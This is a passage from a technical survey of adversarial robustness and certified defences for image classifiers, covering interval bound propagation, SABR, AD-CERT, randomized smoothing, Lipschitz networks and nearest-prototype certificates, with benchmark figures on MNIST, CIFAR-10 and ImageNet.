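1. Start with a rule that requires every bit to be both 0 and 1, so it always says no.
2. For each training example with the label yes, delete the requirements that it violates.
3. Ask an equivalence query around each training example. Every counterexample is a point where the true answer is yes, so delete the requirements that it violates too.

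Each counterexample removes at least one of the 2n requirements, so with m training examples the learner needs at most m + 2n queries. For 80 bits, α = 5% and 95% confidence, about 1,800 examples and 2,000 queries are enough, however many bits the attacker can flip.

Many other classes, including every finite class, are learnable in the same way, but they can require many more queries. Thresholds on a continuous line are an exception, because counterexamples can keep getting closer to the boundary indefinitely. Gourdeau and colleagues restore the guarantee by limiting the attacker's precision.

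Membership queries are much weaker. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that on uniformly random n-bit inputs with b bit flips allowed, 2^b examples and 2^(b−1) membership queries can be too few to learn conjunctions, whatever the query radius. This holds for any b between 2 and n/4. With 80 bits and 20 flips, more than a million examples and half a million queries can be too few.

The difficulty comes from rules that require 2b particular bits. A random input satisfies such a rule with probability 2^(−2b), so the answer to nearly every example and query is "no", which excludes very few rules. But a random input typically violates only about b of the 2b requirements, so the attacker can often satisfy the rule by flipping those bits. The learner therefore has to know the rule exactly on inputs that it almost never sees.

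In practice, it is hard to find someone to answer equivalence queries. If the true label never changes inside the ball, a strong attack can answer them, since any point where the classifier's answer differs from the example's label is a counterexample. Gourdeau and colleagues describe adversarial training as an imperfect version of such queries. If the true label does change, someone has to label the new points. People can label individual points in response to membership queries, but they cannot inspect every point in a ball around a photograph.

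### Ignoring rare perturbations

Robustness is also easier to achieve if the network must give the right label on most of the perturbation ball instead of all of it. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count an input as an error only if the network misclassifies more than a fraction κ of its random perturbations.

For any small κ₀, a class of classifiers can be constructed for which full robustness takes a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/κ₀), while allowing a share κ₀ of errors takes a constant number, the same as ordinary learning. The gap is modest unless κ₀ is tiny, since log₂(1/κ₀) is about 7 when κ₀ is 1% and about 20 when it is one in a million. The class depends on κ₀, and the result does not show that common classes behave this way.

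Their analysis of two Gaussian classes shows why robustness to 99% of a perturbation ball is so much easier to achieve than robustness to all of it. For a linear classifier, only the part of a perturbation that points towards the boundary matters, and in high dimensions a random perturbation is almost perpendicular to that direction. In 3,072 dimensions, 99% of the perturbations in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε move the input less than 0.042ε towards the boundary. Being robust to 99% of the ball therefore requires only full robustness within a radius 24 times smaller.

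Robey and colleagues train networks to minimise the average loss over the fraction κ of randomly drawn perturbations that cause the highest loss. They tested this in 2022 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The last column gives the share of test images that the network labelled correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Clean | PGD attack | 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
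| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| PGD | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

The method improves robustness to random noise by six percentage points over PGD training and keeps almost all of the clean accuracy, but it does not protect against an attacker. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, its accuracy under PGD attack was 26.0%, compared with 94.5% for PGD training. It is a reasonable choice where perturbations come from sensors or the weather, but it reduces the number of examples needed only for robustness to random noise, which is a weaker goal than robustness to attack.

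### Unlabelled and generated images

Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset, and wide neighbourhoods can reduce the number of labels needed even when they do not reduce the number of images. Ashtiani and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Attias and colleagues on learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. If some classifier in H is right throughout every ball, the number of labelled examples needed depends on how many whole balls the class can label in every possible way, not on v. In the example with up to 50 intervals, that count was five at a radius of 0.1, while v was 100. The number of unlabelled examples needed still depends on the full complexity of the class.

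The tolerant learner in the 2025 paper goes through every way of labelling the unlabelled examples and keeps one classifier for each labelling that some classifier in H can match throughout every ball. Wide balls rule out most labellings. With 10,000 unlabelled examples and a count of five, at most about 10²⁰ classifiers remain. The number of labels needed to choose between them grows with the natural logarithm of their number, which is only about 46.

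Nobody could run this procedure, since even 1,000 unlabelled examples have about 10³⁰¹ possible labellings. When no classifier is perfect, the guarantee also weakens to an upper bound of three times the best error under attack, plus α. This bound is uninformative if the best error is a third or more, because it is then at least 100%.

Practical methods use a much simpler procedure. They train a network on the labelled images, use it to label the new ones, and then run adversarial training on both sets. The best CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard in late 2020, by Gowal and colleagues, used extra unlabelled photographs in this way. It had 65.87% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 91.10% clean accuracy, compared with 57.14% and 85.29% for the same architecture without the extra photographs.

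The new images can be synthetic. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with the same architecture and tens of millions of images from a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into pictures step by step. They trained the generator only on CIFAR-10's training images. They also changed other training settings, so the images do not account for the whole gain over the earlier networks. The record in Bunzel's 2026 review of the leaderboard is 75.28%, less than five points higher.

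These gains come from adding examples. The training radius around each one stays at 8/255, and every new image adds another small ball in a place the original images did not cover.

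## Proving robustness over a large region

The extra images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but that score only measures how often attacks fail. An attack tries a few thousand of the images in the ball around a CIFAR-10 image, while a proof has to cover all of them at once. A ball of radius 8/255 contains about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, even counting only whole-number colour levels.

Whether a proof is feasible depends on how the network was trained. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 2/255. It kept 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. Those images may well be safe, since the verifier ran out of time.

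### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every unit in the network as the input varies over an ℓ∞ ball. The ranges in each layer form a box with centre c and radius r, where r has one entry per unit.

1. Start with c = x, and with r equal to ε for every input value.
2. At a linear layer with weights W and biases b, replace c by Wc + b and r by |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
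3. At a ReLU layer, which turns negative values into zero, apply the ReLU to the lower and upper end of each range.
4. After the last layer, compute an upper bound on each wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. If all these bounds are negative, the network gives the correct label throughout the ball.

The ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Take the function

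$$f(x) = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x),$$

computed with two separate ReLU units. Its value is 1 for every x. If x varies over [−ε, ε], each unit has the range [0, ε]. The interval method combines the smallest value of one unit with the largest value of the other, and returns [1 − ε, 1 + ε]. Once ε reaches 1, it can no longer certify that the output is positive.

The two units always have the same value, but the intervals don't record this. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that an interval keeps only the end points and discards the relation between a ReLU's input and its output.

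A more precise verifier keeps such relations and splits the problem into cases. If x is at least zero, both units equal x and the output is 1 + x − x = 1. If x is negative, both units are zero and the output is again 1. These two cases prove the result for every ε. This approach is called branch and bound. Each additional unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input can be positive or negative within the ball, can double the number of cases.

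In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) used interval bounds to count unstable ReLUs in CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation radius of 2/255. In a PGD-trained network, 65.5% were unstable, compared with 1.2% in a network trained on interval bounds. This helps explain why verifiers run out of time on adversarially trained networks.

Interval errors also compound from layer to layer. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers multiply the radius of a box by between 10 and 100, while ReLU layers shrink it by a much smaller factor. Larger input regions increase the errors disproportionately. A ReLU whose input is centred on −1 outputs [0, 1] if the input radius is 2, and [0, 3] if it is 4, so doubling the input radius triples the output radius. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output radius grows faster than the input radius whenever negative ReLU inputs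 are more common than positive ones, as they are in trained networks.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) describes a dataset of three points on a line for which no ReLU network, whatever its shape or weights, allows intervals to prove that the label is constant on every region where it should be. The theorem requires proofs right up to where regions with different labels meet.

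Even when there are gaps between the regions, interval analysis can fail for every network with one hidden layer. If neighbouring points are 2 apart and have alternating labels, it cannot prove any such network robust at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. For α = 0.5, this limit applies from nine points. Networks with one hidden layer that are robust on these points do exist, but interval analysis cannot prove that they are.

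### Training on interval bounds

A trainer can make the bounds tighter by including them in the loss. Let uᵢ be the upper bound on the score of class i minus the score of the correct class. The interval loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{IBP}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{u_i}\Big),$$

which is at least as large as the cross-entropy loss at the worst point in the ball. Each uᵢ is the centre of a range plus its radius, so training lowers the loss both by separating the classes and by shrinking the boxes. A pair of units that cancel, like those in f, increases the radius without changing the output, and training therefore discourages it.

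Mao and colleagues raise the radius from zero to its target value during training, much as Shaeiri and colleagues did on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval training gave 56.0% certified accuracy and 56.1% accuracy under attack, so the verifier could certify nearly every image that the attack failed to break. The network was easier to verify than one trained with PGD but less robust, with accuracy under attack 16 points lower. Its clean accuracy was also lower, at 67.5% compared with 88.7%.

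Tighter bounds during training don't reliably improve certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP, which uses more precise linear bounds for the final output, raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 56.0% to 57.1%, but lowered it at 8/255 from 35.3% to 32.6%. Mao and colleagues cite work that attributes such failures to a loss that is hard to minimise because it is discontinuous and overly sensitive to the weights.

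### SABR: small boxes inside the ball

Müller and colleagues keep the simple interval bounds but apply them to a much smaller region. Their method, SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), trains on each example as follows:

1. Run PGD in the full ball of radius ε to find a point with a high loss.
2. Choose a smaller radius τ = λε, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Move the point back towards the example, if necessary, until a box of radius τ around it fits inside the full ball.
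4. Propagate this small box through the network and train on its interval loss.

With λ = 1, SABR is interval training, and as λ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training. Müller and colleagues analysed a network trained with λ = 0.05 and a perturbation radius of 2/255. Each small box had a radius of 0.1/255 and filled about 10⁻³⁹⁹⁷ of the ball's volume, so a low SABR loss does not prove robustness in the rest of the ball.

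Certificates at the full radius are still possible because training and proof are separate steps. After training, Müller and colleagues run a branch-and-bound verifier, MN-BaB, on the whole ball of radius ε. The proof depends only on the trained weights, so it is valid whatever loss was used in training. Training only has to produce a network that the verifier can handle. The SABR network had 3.7% unstable ReLUs, about three times as many as the interval-trained network but far fewer than the PGD-trained one.

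The method needs a precise verifier. As Müller and colleagues reduced λ, the accuracy certified with intervals alone fell quickly. The accuracy certified with MN-BaB rose at first, because the networks became more accurate, and fell only when the boxes were too small to keep the networks verifiable.

SABR originally reached 62.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, ten percentage points more than interval training. When Mao and colleagues tuned both methods equally well, SABR's lead at that radius was 7.6 points. At 8/255, its lead was only 0.06 points, although its clean accuracy was four points higher.

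### Certified accuracy at small and large radii

The newest comparison comes from Melis and colleagues, whose method AD-CERT combines the interval loss with adversarial distillation. They first train a "teacher" network adversarially. They then train a "student" network of the same architecture to match, on attacked images, the probabilities that the teacher gives to the unaltered images:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\big\|\,f_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}.$$

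The weight α controls the balance between robustness to attacks and tight bounds. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, except in the last column, where the second figure is the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Interval training | SABR | AD-CERT | Teacher (clean / attacked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
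| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9% / 98.3% | 99.1% / 98.4% | 99.3% / 98.5% | 99.5% / 99.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5% / 93.8% | 98.7% / 93.7% | 98.9% / 94.0% | 99.4% / 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5% / 56.0% | 77.9% / 63.6% | 79.2% / 65.1% | 88.7% / 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5% / 35.3% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 73.6% / 42.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8% / 19.8% | 30.6% / 21.0% | 40.1% / 28.2% | 46.8% / 33.2% |

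On MNIST, certified training barely reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the AD-CERT network's clean accuracy is 20 percentage points lower than its teacher's. But its certified accuracy is 35.8% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.7%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between those figures. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 42.0%, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images.

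In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, with 40.4%. Its architecture limits how fast its outputs can change. SortNet ranks lower at 2/255, where its certified accuracy is 56.9%. Both figures are far below the 75.28% accuracy of the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard under AutoAttack at 8/255, although differences in network size and training data also contribute to that gap. The comparison includes no radius above 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

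Certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six training methods on MNIST at radius 0.3. All six networks failed certification on 452 of the 10,000 test digits. If the failures were independent, almost no digit would have failed on all six. Some inputs therefore seem harder for every method, which is a reason to consider a separate radius for each input.

### Randomized smoothing

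Interval methods and branch and bound have to analyse every layer, which becomes impractical for large networks. Randomized smoothing only has to run the network on noisy copies of the input and count the votes for each class. Each copy is made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. The tolerant learners in the previous section use a similar voting step.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far this majority vote can be trusted. If the top class has probability at least p under the noise, and p is above one half, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

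$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The proof considers the worst network that is consistent with p. An attacker who adds δ to the input moves the centre of the noise by δ. The most damaging arrangement puts all points of other classes behind a flat wall perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input. After the move, the probability of the top class is

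$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half until ‖δ‖₂ reaches R. Since some network really could have this wall, no larger radius follows from p alone.

The certified region is an ℓ2 ball, so it covers only much smaller ℓ∞ changes. An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 guarantees robustness up to an ℓ∞ radius of about 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet images with 150,528 values, the same ℓ2 radius guarantees only 0.76/255.

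### Samples, noise and the largest possible radius

Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound from n noisy copies. Even if all n copies get the same label, the bound cannot reach 1. With a failure probability of 0.1%, the best possible bound is 0.001^(1/n), which caps the certified radius:

| Noisy copies | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
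| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

This cap would apply even to a network that gave every input the same label. Because more copies help so little, certifying a much larger radius requires more noise.

More noise lowers accuracy, because it also hides the features that distinguish the classes. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, or 24 times the certified radius of 1.16. The network has to be trained on such noisy images to classify them well, which *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists as a main limitation, since it degrades clean accuracy and prevents direct certification of existing networks. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found the following trade-off:

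| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

Their paper also reports 19% certified accuracy at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.5. This cannot be right, because the 100,000 copies they used limit the radius to 1.91 at that σ. The figure probably belongs to a network with a larger σ.

Certification took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, as *RRISE* (2026) also reports. *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the result of the vote. Without a certificate, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies, but it gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was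 too close.

### Lipschitz bounds and an abstain class

A Lipschitz constant limits how quickly the class scores can change anywhere in the input space, which adversarial training does not do. If each class's score changes by at most K per unit of distance, the gap between two scores changes by at most 2K. So if the highest score exceeds every other by at least m, the label cannot change within a distance of m/(2K).

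*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that this certificate takes a single run of the network. However, a useful K is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but usually a very loose one, because the directions one layer stretches most may not be the ones the next layer stretches most. For the function f, the two linear layers each have an ℓ2 constant of √2, so the product is 2, even though f always outputs 1. This bound therefore certifies a positive sign only within a distance of 0.5.

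Researchers therefore build networks from layers that never increase distances, so that the product is at most 1, and train them to produce large gaps. These networks used to be hard to scale. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. They report certified accuracy up to eight points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1.

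A classifier with more than one label cannot be robust at every input, because some inputs must lie close to a boundary. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) makes the same point and notes that a strip must separate areas with different labels, in which either label is acceptable. Leino and colleagues (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, fill this strip with an additional output that means "abstain". If j is the class with the highest score, the abstain score is

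$$z_{\text{abstain}} = \max_{i \neq j}\big(z_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon\big),$$

where z_i is the score of class i and K_i bounds how fast it can change. The classifier answers only if z_j is higher than the abstain score. Suppose the top two scores are 3 and 1.2, and every K is 1. At ε = 0.5 the abstain score is 2.2, so the classifier answers. At ε = 1 it is 3.2, and the classifier abstains.

When the classifier answers on an input, no other input within ε has a different top class. This holds everywhere in the input space, even far from any example, and requires neither an attack nor a separate verifier. Any two inputs with different answers are therefore more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would have two different top classes. CCAT also abstains on some inputs, but it uses attacks to learn when to abstain and has no such guarantee. Increasing ε makes the classifier abstain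 more often.

### Certificates from distances to prototypes

Voronoi cells suggest another way to prove robustness. A nearest-prototype classifier stores a small set of labelled points, called prototypes, and gives each input the label of the closest one. If an input is at distance A from its closest prototype and at distance B from the closest prototype of any other class, then by the triangle inequality its label cannot change within

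$$\frac{B - A}{2}.$$

As in the proof by Yang and colleagues, a perturbation changes each distance by at most the length of the perturbation. The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

In the Euclidean norm, the flat walls between cells allow a larger certified radius than the triangle inequality does. In the four-example dataset from the section on Voronoi cells, with its examples as prototypes, the point (0, 2.5) is 2.5 from the red prototype at (0, 0) and about 3.2 from the blue one at (2, 0), so the triangle inequality guarantees a radius of 0.35. The nearest wall between red and blue cells is 0.5 away, midway between the red prototype at (0, 0) and the other blue prototype at (0, 6).

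*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives efficient methods for computing the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as well as lower bounds on that size. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* reports that Voráček and Hein's ℓ2 classifier had the best certified accuracy on MNIST of any deterministic method, about six points above an earlier prototype classifier at a radius of 1.58.

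Their CIFAR-10 result uses the perceptual distance LPIPS in place of pixel distance. The classifier had 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy, the latter about four times the accuracy that the AlexNet version of perceptual training kept under attack. Nearest neighbours on raw pixels does much worse even on unaltered images, so the choice of distance matters greatly for cell-like classifiers. But any faults in LPIPS also affect the certificate, and two images that are close under LPIPS can still show different things.

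### What a certificate leaves out

All these methods prove only that the network's prediction is constant within a region, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a network can be confidently wrong about an image and still have a valid certificate for it. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by comparing the prediction with the test label, but that label was assigned only to the image at the centre of the region.

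A certificate also covers only the perturbations in its region. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on digits with 15 kinds of corruption. Certified training helped with several kinds but failed when the brightness changed, even though the digits were still readable.

The correct label can change within a large region, so a classifier that keeps its label constant there can be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found that hand edits within a radius of 0.3 changed the label people gave to 26% of MNIST digits. If those digits are typical, a classifier that always agreed with people could have at most about 74% certified accuracy at that radius. AD-CERT reaches 94%, so for at least a fifth of the test digits, its certificate covers an image that people would label differently.
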